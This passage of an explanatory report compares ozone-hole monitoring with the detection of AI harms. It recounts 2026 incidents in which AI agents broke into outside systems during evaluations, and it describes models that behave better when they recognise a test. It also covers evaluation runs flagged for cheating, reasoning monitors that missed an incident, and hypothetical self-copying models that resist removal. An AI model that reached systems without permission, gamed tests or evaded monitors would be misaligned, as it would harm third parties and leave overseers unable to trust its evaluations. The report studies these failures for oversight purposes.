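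The 2026 *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*, a new international assessment, is a more likely source of the agencies' date. Scientists met in Geneva in July 2026 to review its executive summary. NOAA's timetable listed the summary for completion in September, between the two announcements. The 55-page summary is now public, and the full report is due at the end of the year. The timing makes a revised projection plausible but does not prove that the agencies took their date from the assessment.

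Feedstock emissions could explain a later date. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reported that these emissions and space debris could delay the recovery of the global ozone layer by up to a decade, towards the 2070s. The delay over Antarctica may be different. The higher estimate of chlorine that Lickley and colleagues proposed in 2024 could be another reason.

The change may also be smaller than it sounds. A shift from 2068 to 2071, for example, would turn "late 2060s" into "2070s". The 2022 assessment's central estimate for Antarctic ozone recovery was 2066, but its range of 2049 to 2077 already included the early 2070s.

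### Fewer instruments to watch the recovery

In September 2026, WMO warned that the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery is disappearing (Arete News, *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks*, 2026). The loss matters more now than it would have in the 1980s, when ozone over Antarctica was falling by about 5 DU each September. The expected gain is now less than a third of that, so the measurements have to be more stable to detect it.

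Satellites cannot provide that stability alone, because each lasts for a limited time and scientists have to join its record to its successor's. He and colleagues report differences of 1 to 2% between successive TOMS-type instruments. At 250 DU, that is 2.5 to 5 DU, or about two to three years of the expected September recovery. Uncorrected, a switch between satellites could look like a sudden recovery or a relapse.

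Scientists use measurements from ground stations to correct satellite records. One of the records that He and colleagues used combines data from 15 satellite instruments, all adjusted in this way. The Dobson record at the South Pole goes back to 1962, so it covers the years before, during and after the growth of the hole. Nobody can later fill a gap in such a record. The ground-based record that Steinbrecht and colleagues use for the upper stratosphere already has only seven stations, and its values do not always agree with the satellite data.

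Instruments that measure gases at different altitudes are also at risk. NASA's Aura satellite, launched in 2004, carries one of these, the Microwave Limb Sounder, which measures ozone, chlorine monoxide and hydrogen chloride. Wang and colleagues needed data by altitude for their fingerprint. Salawitch and colleagues (2025) warned in *The Imminent Data Desert* that Aura and other ageing missions would soon end, with few replacements planned. Instruments that measure only total ozone could still show the size of the hole, but not whether chlorine or the weather had changed it.

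Monitoring of the ODS themselves has gaps too. Rigby's group could trace CFC-11 to eastern China because the stations at Gosan and Hateruma are downwind of it. Much of the world has no such stations nearby, and the source of part of the rise in CFC-11 emissions was never confirmed. Emissions from an illegal factory in one of those regions would show up first in the global average, where the last case took five years to recognise.

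## Do AI developers and evaluators face similar gaps in detection?

In the summer of 2026, several AI companies discovered that their models had broken into other organisations' computers, in some cases months earlier. The models were working as agents, using software tools over many steps without a person directing each one. The companies already had records of the agents' actions but had not searched them for break-ins, much as the British Antarctic Survey (BAS) had its unprocessed sheets. These delays were far shorter than the delay in discovering the ozone hole, but AI is harder to measure than ozone in other ways.

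### Five cases from 2026

OpenAI published its own account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and Anthropic published its own in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* covers the Australian case and draws on emails and messages tabled in parliament. The Google dates are less certain because they come from statements to journalists, reported in Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026).

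| Systems reached | Event | Who recognised it, and when | Lag | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third parties, by an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 | January | Anthropic, August | About 7 months | September |
| Three organisations, by three other Claude models | From April | Anthropic, 24 July | Up to 3 or 4 months | Victims told from 27 July, public on 30 July |
| Three companies, by Google's Gemini | May | Irregular, the firm running the test, by late July | 2 to 3 months | 18 September |
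| Australia's Medicare statistics portal, by an OpenAI agent | 19 June | OpenAI, by 12 August | At most 8 weeks | Government told 10 September, public on 24 September |
| Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, by OpenAI agents | From 11 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July; OpenAI, 20 July | 5 days; 9 days | Hugging Face on 16 July, OpenAI on 21 July |

An earlier article, Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, dates the Medicare breach to 18 June. Both dates can be right, because the breach happened between 4 and 5 a.m. in eastern Australia, when it was still the previous day in California.

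Hugging Face is the only victim reported to have noticed the intrusion on its own. The two organisations that Anthropic first managed to reach had noticed nothing. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs events from a conference talk by OpenAI. It reports that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

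OpenAI was slower than the nine-day figure implies. One of its agents had reached the internet without permission on 26 May, eight weeks before the company linked the events, and an internal team saw such activity within days. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant the earlier activity was. NASA's satellite team similarly lacked the Halley readings because another organisation held them, whereas at OpenAI both groups worked for the same company.

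The Hugging Face case then prompted Anthropic and OpenAI to look for earlier incidents. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and by the next day had found three incidents in 141,006 evaluation runs. OpenAI also began a review after the Hugging Face case and found the Medicare breach. Slow processing, which had delayed BAS, therefore explains little of the delay in detecting the AI incidents, because most of that delay passed before anyone searched.

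The quick search also missed a case because Anthropic had left out a set of transcripts, the step-by-step records of what a model did, not knowing that those runs had internet access. It found the January incident in August while gathering material for outside investigators. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million, about 2%, for Claude to review, since people could not read so many. Farman's warning about stations calibrated to the same standard applies here, because a model that checks related models may share their blind spots.

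Short lags among the known cases are weak evidence that lags are generally short. If the average lag were three years, and every undiscovered incident had the same chance of coming to light in any month, about 15% of incidents would still surface within six months. In 2026, those would be the only recent incidents anyone knew about.

Break-ins are also easier to recognise than a slow decline, because each has a victim and a date. A gradual change in how models behave is a closer match to the ozone loss. Looking back, OpenAI found that agents had increasingly probed the limits of their tools and searched for hidden files during a training run that contributed to the model behind the Hugging Face attack. Plotting how often they did this as the run progressed might have shown the rise earlier, as plotting each October's ozone levels would have at Halley.

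### From knowing to telling

OpenAI had recorded the Medicare incident by 12 August but did not write to the Australian government until 29 days later. It sent the email to an address where Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, takes security tips from the public. Staff first saw it almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent it. Jonathan Shanklin's 1983 letter to NASA had similarly gone astray, to a group that worked on balloons.

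Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI for the delay. He also said the investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and accepted that it should have handled its response better.

Google confirmed the incidents about seven weeks after Irregular's warning, and only when the Wall Street Journal asked, according to Anews' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026). Google explained the delay by saying that nobody had come to harm. It compared the episode to a bug bounty, a scheme in which companies pay outsiders to report security flaws.

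BAS and NASA had also held results back, but mainly because they were unsure of them or were waiting for a conference. Companies have another reason to stay quiet, because disclosure can bring legal trouble. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena over the Hugging Face attack, and other states asked it to preserve documents.

### Tasks longer than the tests can measure

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, summarises a model's ability as a "time horizon". It gives the model tasks, works out how long each would take a skilled person, and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. In simplified form, it fits the curve

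$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half.

In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR says that horizon estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To see why, suppose a model completes 80% of eight-hour tasks. Its horizon is 32 hours if the slope of the fitted curve, β, is 1, but 128 hours if β is 0.5. Only results on longer tasks could show which slope is right, so without enough of them the estimate depends on the assumed curve.

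NASA's software had the same difficulty with ozone levels below 200 DU, the level in its lowest standard profile. The satellite team could calculate new profiles, but METR has to find or build new tasks that would each take a skilled person more than two working days.

How evaluators treat flagged data can also change their results. METR's June 2026 estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two OpenAI models involved in the Hugging Face attack, is 11.3 hours if runs that METR flagged for cheating count as failures and more than 270 hours if they count as successes.

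A sound ground station could show whether a flagged satellite reading was right. Even if METR confirmed that the model had cheated in every flagged run, there would still be no single correct time horizon, because a model that gets the answer by breaking the rules has shown some ability, but not necessarily the ability the task was designed to test.

### Models that recognise a test

Unlike ozone, which absorbs ultraviolet light the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it, an AI model may act differently when it recognises a test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, studied this with OpenAI in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). The researchers trained models to avoid covert actions, such as withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. In OpenAI's o3, the rate of such actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

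But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test. Further experiments showed that this awareness made covert actions rarer and that removing it made them more common. The researchers therefore could not rule out that some of the improvement came from models recognising the tests.

Let a be the share of tests that a model recognises, r₁ its rate of misbehaviour in those and r₂ its rate in the rest. The measured rate is

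$$M=a\,r_1+(1-a)\,r_2$$

If a model never behaves unsafely when it suspects a test (r₁ = 0) but does so in 10% of the tasks it thinks are real (r₂ = 10%), the measured rate depends on the share of test tasks it suspects (a). Raising that share from 20% to 80% lowers the measured rate from 8% to 2%, although the model is no safer when it thinks a task is real. Farman's October averages were a similar mixture, but he could separate the days before the polar vortex broke up from those after it. Evaluators cannot always separate their results this way, because a model does not always reveal whether it suspects a test.

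Anthropic's incidents involved the opposite mistake. Its prompts told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, and some of them then treated real systems as part of the exercise. In July the company accepted that these models honestly believed the systems were part of it. It later withdrew that judgement and said it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

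The change of mind came from experiments with Claude Mythos 5, which had uploaded malicious software to a public site. Anthropic reran the model from selected points in the transcript and added stronger signs that the systems were real. The model's responses acknowledged a greater risk of harm, but it continued until the evidence was unambiguous.

In a simulated copy of the incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so the 30% rate is a poor guide to what they would do on the real internet.

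Reading a model's reasoning is one way to check for this, but it has limits. Anthropic found that a new monitor that reads reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. OpenAI found in evaluations that the reasoning of its newer model, Astra, can reveal substantially less about possible misbehaviour, according to Fortune (2026).

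Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed such serious behaviour. They had never included a hacking exercise with no permitted solution and a mix of realistic and artificial signs. The ozone models had a similar gap because they left out polar clouds.

### Outside evaluators and reporting duties

Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to examine the Hugging Face attack, but only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period leaves out the warnings in May and June and the alert that finally led to the discovery. METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader. It lasts eight weeks, can be extended, covers transcripts from outside the incident dates, and allows employees to share confidential information.

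Both investigations began after the damage was done. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside it. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match this. Such evaluators could notice problems while a model is still in training. But the pledges are voluntary, and a company can restrict what its evaluators see.

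Working with an outside firm does not guarantee an independent check either. One firm, Irregular, was involved in the tests behind incidents at Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. A source told Sabin that Irregular and the AI companies had not fully agreed on testing procedures and safeguards. One misunderstanding could therefore affect several developers at once. NASA had also relied on an outside check, which failed when the South Pole station sent wrong readings.

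In one case, researchers with no special access, led by the Nightingale Collective, found roughly 17,000 posts by AI agents on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, so the change was easy to see, as it was in Halley's long, quiet record. The researchers rebuilt deleted pages from the edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode, and its leaders had reportedly known for weeks.

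Reporting rules do not clearly cover such a case. The European code of practice that OpenAI signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the wiki posts do not clearly fit either category. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Fortune that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover such events. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, define an incident more broadly, to include events that could have caused harm but did not.

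OpenAI published a voluntary framework on 16 September, along with six previously undisclosed incidents. The framework's deadlines are six business days for incidents ready for disclosure and twelve for those that need a minor investigation, according to an Australian official's email quoted by Information Age. The Medicare breach became public about six weeks after OpenAI recorded it.

A duty to report works better when someone else can check the reports. Scientists could detect the unreported CFC-11 because the gas mixes into air that anyone can sample. AI agents sometimes leave traces on public websites, but most of the evidence is in private logs held by the companies that would have to report on themselves.

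### No common unit

A Dobson unit means the same thing in a 1957 reading from Halley as in a 1983 satellite map. AI has no single agreed measure like this, and no equivalent of the 220 DU threshold used to define the ozone hole. A time horizon measures the length of tasks, while a rate of covert actions depends on the scenarios in the test.

Developers also lack a long baseline. Halley had 17 years of October ozone values from before the clear decline. Anthropic began its cybersecurity evaluations in February 2025 with 40 exercises and has changed the set as models have improved. When a score changes, the cause may be the model, the test or both. Few publications in the debate about AI seem to use the ozone case. The Montreal Protocol is better known in that debate as a possible model for treaties than the ozone hole is as a lesson in detection.

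AI researchers can restart a stored model from the same point many times, an advantage over ozone scientists, who can never observe October 1983 again. Anthropic did this with an internal research model that had stopped its attack after realising that its target was real. The model continued the attack in most reruns, so it may have stopped in the actual incident by luck.

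## What persists after an AI harm is noticed, and for how long?

The atmospheric lifetime of CFC-12 is about a century, whatever anyone decides after releasing it. How long a harmful AI model stays in use, by contrast, depends mainly on who holds the copies. A developer can switch off a model that runs only on its own servers, but nobody can recall one that thousands of people have downloaded. A model inside a household device may run until the owner throws the device away.

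### Hosted models

People use a hosted model through an app such as ChatGPT or through an API, a connection that lets other companies' software send it requests. The developer could cut off both within hours, but customers make that difficult. For example, OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and critics called one version of it far too agreeable, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026). OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT in August 2025 but restored it within 24 hours, after paying customers objected, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI removed it again on 13 February 2026. By then, only 0.1% of users chose it on a given day, according to OpenAI (2026), but that is still 100,000 people for every 100 million users.

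Software that used GPT-4o through the API kept working. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists 23 October 2026 as the API shutdown date for the original version. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring its main models, unless safety or legal compliance requires it to move faster. Some customers may be able to keep a model past its shutdown date by arranging dedicated capacity.

| Model version | Released | API shutdown | Time available |
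|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | June 2023 | October 2026 | 40 months |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | October 2026 | 29 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2026 | 16 months |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | None in the list, last updated in July 2026 | Unknown |

OpenAI even recommends GPT-5.5 as the new base for customers who must replace their own adapted versions of GPT-4.

None of these retirements was an emergency. OpenAI retired GPT-4o because most people had moved to newer models, so the dates show how long a routine retirement takes, not how fast the company could act in an emergency. The training pauses of 2026 were much shorter. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. But such a pause delays new models and leaves the existing ones running, much as a halt in CFC production leaves the CFCs already in the atmosphere.

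### Released weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them and suitable hardware can run the model. Websites such as Hugging Face can delist an open-weight model, which stops many casual users from finding it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a determined person can still get a copy if someone has stored it or posted it elsewhere. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. Weights do not wear out, so someone can get a stored copy running again in a day, even if nobody has used it for ten years.

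People widely copy and modify these models. Hugging Face counted 2.045 billion downloads of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, in 2026, according to The Next Web's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model*. It also counted 151,448 derivatives, models made by altering a Qwen model. Alibaba claims more than 300,000. Delisting or fixing the original does not remove or repair its derivatives. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 21% of downloads on Hugging Face were of models adapted by fine-tuning, a short round of extra training on chosen examples.

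Downloads are a poor measure of use, since one download may serve a million people or nobody. *The ATOM Report* (2026) still relies mainly on them because there is little other public data. Hugging Face (2026) reports that the 200 most popular models on its site account for 49.6% of all downloads, and that about half of its more than 2 million models have fewer than 200 downloads each. Delisting a few popular models would therefore make casual access much harder.

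Open-weight models also limit how much a company gains by withdrawing a hosted model. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January, using an index that combines many tests. Other estimates are somewhat longer:

- CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025. GLM-5.2 appeared in June 2026, so the gap was about six months.
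- The UK's AI Security Institute, AISI, put the gap in hacking ability at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in its earlier tests.
- Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a later estimate, from October 2026, of 6 to 7 months for hacking ability.

These gaps are about as long as some of the detection lags of 2026. By the time Anthropic recognised the January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, GLM-5.2 had matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's short hacking tasks. GLM-5.2 would not necessarily behave as Claude did, but withdrawing Opus 4.6 would no longer have stopped other people from using a model with that level of skill.

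### Models built into products

Companies also build open-weight models into their products, which then inherit any flaws. Like the banks of CFCs in old refrigerators and foams, these products stay in use after production stops, and nobody has a full list of where they are. But a refrigerator releases its gas only once, often when someone scraps it, while a product with a flawed model can do harm every year until someone scraps it. An update can also repair the product remotely, if the manufacturer still exists and the product can connect to it.

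### Chips, data centres and power

Servers typically stay in use for five or six years, data-centre buildings for a few decades, and gas-fired power stations for 30 years or more. These are rough planning figures, and heavy demand can keep old chips running longer. According to the news site Tom's Hardware, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, much of it in data centres. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that investment by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since GPT-4's release in 2023, and that demand for AI output still seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it.

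Hardware outlasts most models, but its service life is a poor guide to how long a harm will last, because the chips that ran a flawed model can run a corrected one, or a weather forecast, the next day. CFC-12 already in the air can't be switched to a harmless use in this way. Power supply is a partial exception, since a gas-fired station built for a data centre emits carbon dioxide whatever the chips are running.

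Computing capacity limits how many copies of a model can run at once, so closing data centres would reduce the harm from models too large to run anywhere else. But that limit does not last long, because smaller models soon match larger ones. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier.

### The one-box model, adapted

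The one-box model of the atmosphere can describe AI with two changes. People can copy models, and the harm that each copy does can change over time. Let N be the number of copies in use and h the harm each does in a year. Total harm per year is then

$$H(t)=N(t)\,h(t)$$

and the number of copies changes at the rate

$$\frac{dN}{dt}=P+gN-\frac{N}{T}$$

Here P is the number of copies the developer adds each year, g is the number of new copies that users make each year from each existing one, and T is the average time a copy stays in use. Suppose that better defences reduce h by a steady fraction δ a year. If the developer stops distributing the model, P is zero and

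$$H(t)=H_0\,e^{-(1/T+\delta-g)\,t}$$

where H₀ is the yearly harm at that moment. Harm falls only if

$$\frac{1}{T}+\delta>g$$

and the total future harm is then H₀ divided by (1/T + δ − g). CFCs do not copy themselves, and a chlorine atom destroys ozone as well in 2026 as it did in 1986. For them g and δ are both zero, which leaves the original model.

The cases below all start with 100 units of harm a year at the moment someone notices the problem. The assumptions are invented.

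In the hosted case, the developer gives six months' notice. Constant use until the shutdown adds 50 units. Then 5% of the use continues on dedicated capacity for another year, adding 5 more. If the developer switched the model off within a day, the total would be about 0.3 units.

A copy of an open-weight model stays in use for two years on average, so 1/T is 0.5. Users make 0.3 new copies a year from each existing one, and defences improve by 0.2 a year. Harm therefore shrinks by 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.4 a year, and total harm is 100/0.4 = 250 units.

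Suppose a harmful AI system is embedded in 100 products, each of which does one unit of harm a year. After three months an update repairs 60 of them, which have done 60 × 0.25 = 15 units of harm by then. The other 40 never receive the update and last eight years on average, so they do another 40 × 8 = 320 units.

| Case | Harm per year after five years | Total future harm |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted, with six months' notice | 0 | 55 |
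| Open-weight | 14 | 250 |
| Embedded | 21 | 335 |

The embedded case is the worst only because of the share of products assumed never to receive the update. If the update reached 90% of products, the total would drop to about 103.

### Copying and defences

Small changes in the open-weight case can reverse the result. If users make 0.8 copies a year instead of 0.3, harm grows by about 10% a year and reaches 165 units a year after five years, although the developer has released nothing new. If defences also improve at 0.7 a year instead of 0.2, harm falls to 14 units a year after five years, even though the number of copies more than quadruples.

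In a report quoted by Constellation Research, Hugging Face counted 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day throughout the first seven months of 2026 and concluded that launches of new models were not the only cause. That is about 66,000 to 77,000 a year, or 43 to 51% of the total. But the daily number stayed roughly constant, while a fixed g would make it rise as the stock grew. Some of the derivatives came from new Qwen models, and many may have no users. The figures show that people keep altering released models between launches, but they do not give a value for g.

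Older models can also remain popular. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports that no model from 2026 was among the 25 most downloaded. This is weak evidence, because the article appears to be machine-drafted and older models have had more time to accumulate downloads. The article also reports that 83% of all downloads are of models with fewer than a billion parameters, very small by current standards. If so, most downloads are of models with little of the ability that worries safety researchers.

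People abandon old models when better ones appear, as most users of GPT-4o did. That shortens T for the old model, but total harm falls only if the replacement is safer. For example, a criminal who switches to a more capable model is still at least as dangerous.

It is harder to tell how fast defences improve. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that open models help defenders because a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. His company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities openly, replies that the benefit to defenders is overstated. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, he points out that a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

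An Epoch AI experiment from October 2026 supports Papadatos's point about speed. Software makers often publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. These attacks stop working once users update, but each newly published fix gives attackers another opportunity.

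The *International AI Safety Report* finds little concrete evidence of how well society's wider defences work against AI risks. These defences include screening orders for synthetic DNA and preparing for cyberattacks. Developers can do more before release. The report also describes research in which removing harmful material from the training data prevented harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards, though it may also weaken useful abilities.

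### Is the Montreal Protocol a precedent for AI?

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis propose an international body to control the most advanced AI. They cite the Montreal Protocol as proof that governments can agree to phase out a dangerous technology. In their summary, scientists discovered that CFCs were making a hole in the ozone layer, and the world then switched to safer chemicals called HFCs.

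Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before anyone had proved what caused the hole, which makes it a stronger precedent for AI because it shows that governments can act on incomplete evidence. But HFCs and similar chemicals replaced CFCs in only a minority of their former uses, so the ozone case gives little support to a plan for AI that relies on a single safe replacement.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), by Markov Grey and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, attributes the Montreal Protocol's success to clear scientific agreement, available substitutes, and money and technology for developing countries. They think AI governance could borrow some of this, but they note that AI develops faster, involves more kinds of actors, and gives countries and companies more immediate reasons to compete.

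The biggest difficulty is finding substitutes. A refrigerator cools just as well with a chlorine-free gas, so its owner loses nothing by switching. With AI, the useful ability is sometimes also the dangerous one. A model that finds software flaws helps both companies trying to repair them and criminals trying to exploit them, and a substitute without that ability would help neither. Other harms are easier to remove through design. A chatbot can do the same work while flattering its users less, although the protests over GPT-4o show that some people will prefer the old version.

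Few companies made CFCs, and only a few train the most capable AI models, so limits on training or release could work somewhat like limits on CFC production. Once a model is released, though, any of Hugging Face's 13 million users can modify it and publish the result, whereas the owner of an old refrigerator could leak CFCs but not make more. A treaty that stopped new releases would not remove the models already in circulation, just as the Montreal Protocol did not remove the CFCs already in circulation.

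Governments would also need a way to catch violators. Scientists used air samples to trace illegal CFC-11 to eastern China. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for tools that trace harmful models to their origin. Developers can already hide identifying patterns in a model's weights, but researchers do not yet know how to make the patterns survive determined efforts to modify the model.

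According to the International Science Council, Charles Sabel and David Victor credit the Montreal Protocol's institutions with encouraging industries to experiment and with monitoring the results. They apply this lesson to climate policy, but accept that a few chemicals were an easier target than all greenhouse gases. The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024) similarly recommends the treaty's mix of incentives, penalties and regular reporting as a model for computer security. Either approach could help with AI even where no perfect substitute exists, but both need reliable information about what companies are doing.

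The legal form, a general convention followed by a protocol with limits, is the easiest part to copy. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos recommend this design for AI because separate treaties for different problems could fragment the law. Duncan Cass-Beggs and his colleagues have proposed a convention with nine possible protocols. The two-step design would let governments start before they agree on details, but it would not make them agree on limits later.

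### Could it be too late before anyone sees the harm?

By 1974 it was already too late to prevent the ozone hole, although nobody would see it for years. It could likewise be too late to prevent harm from an AI model if its developer publishes the weights before anyone discovers what the model can do. Nobody can reverse a release, and tests sometimes miss serious behaviour, so the Singapore Consensus recommends that developers try retraining a model for harmful purposes before releasing it. Nobody has yet proven that any model released so far could cause a catastrophe. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that catastrophic misuse of open-weight models has not been seen on a wide scale, but warns against treating this as evidence that they are safe.

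The *International AI Safety Report* warns that small increases in risk can build up even if each seems acceptable by itself. If ten releases in a row each raised the risk by 5%, the risk would end up 63% higher than at the start, and withdrawing the tenth model would undo only the last increase.

Theft could make a hosted model as permanent as a released one. According to the report, there were no known, publicly confirmed cases of stolen weights as of December 2025, but research suggests that data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. A theft could also go unnoticed, so the developer might wrongly believe it could still switch the model off.

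Harm could also persist if hospitals, banks or governments relied on a model so heavily that switching it off did more damage than leaving it on. The return of GPT-4o shows that users can delay a model's retirement, but those users wanted a familiar chatbot, and OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT six months later. Dependence strong enough to make retirement impossible is still conjecture.

So is a model that copies itself to outside computers and resists removal. Its copying would raise g in the adapted equation, and it might also lower δ by changing its behaviour to get around new defences. CFC molecules cannot copy themselves or adapt in this way. The agents in the 2026 break-ins reached other organisations' computers without permission, but the models behind them ran on servers that the models' developers could shut down.
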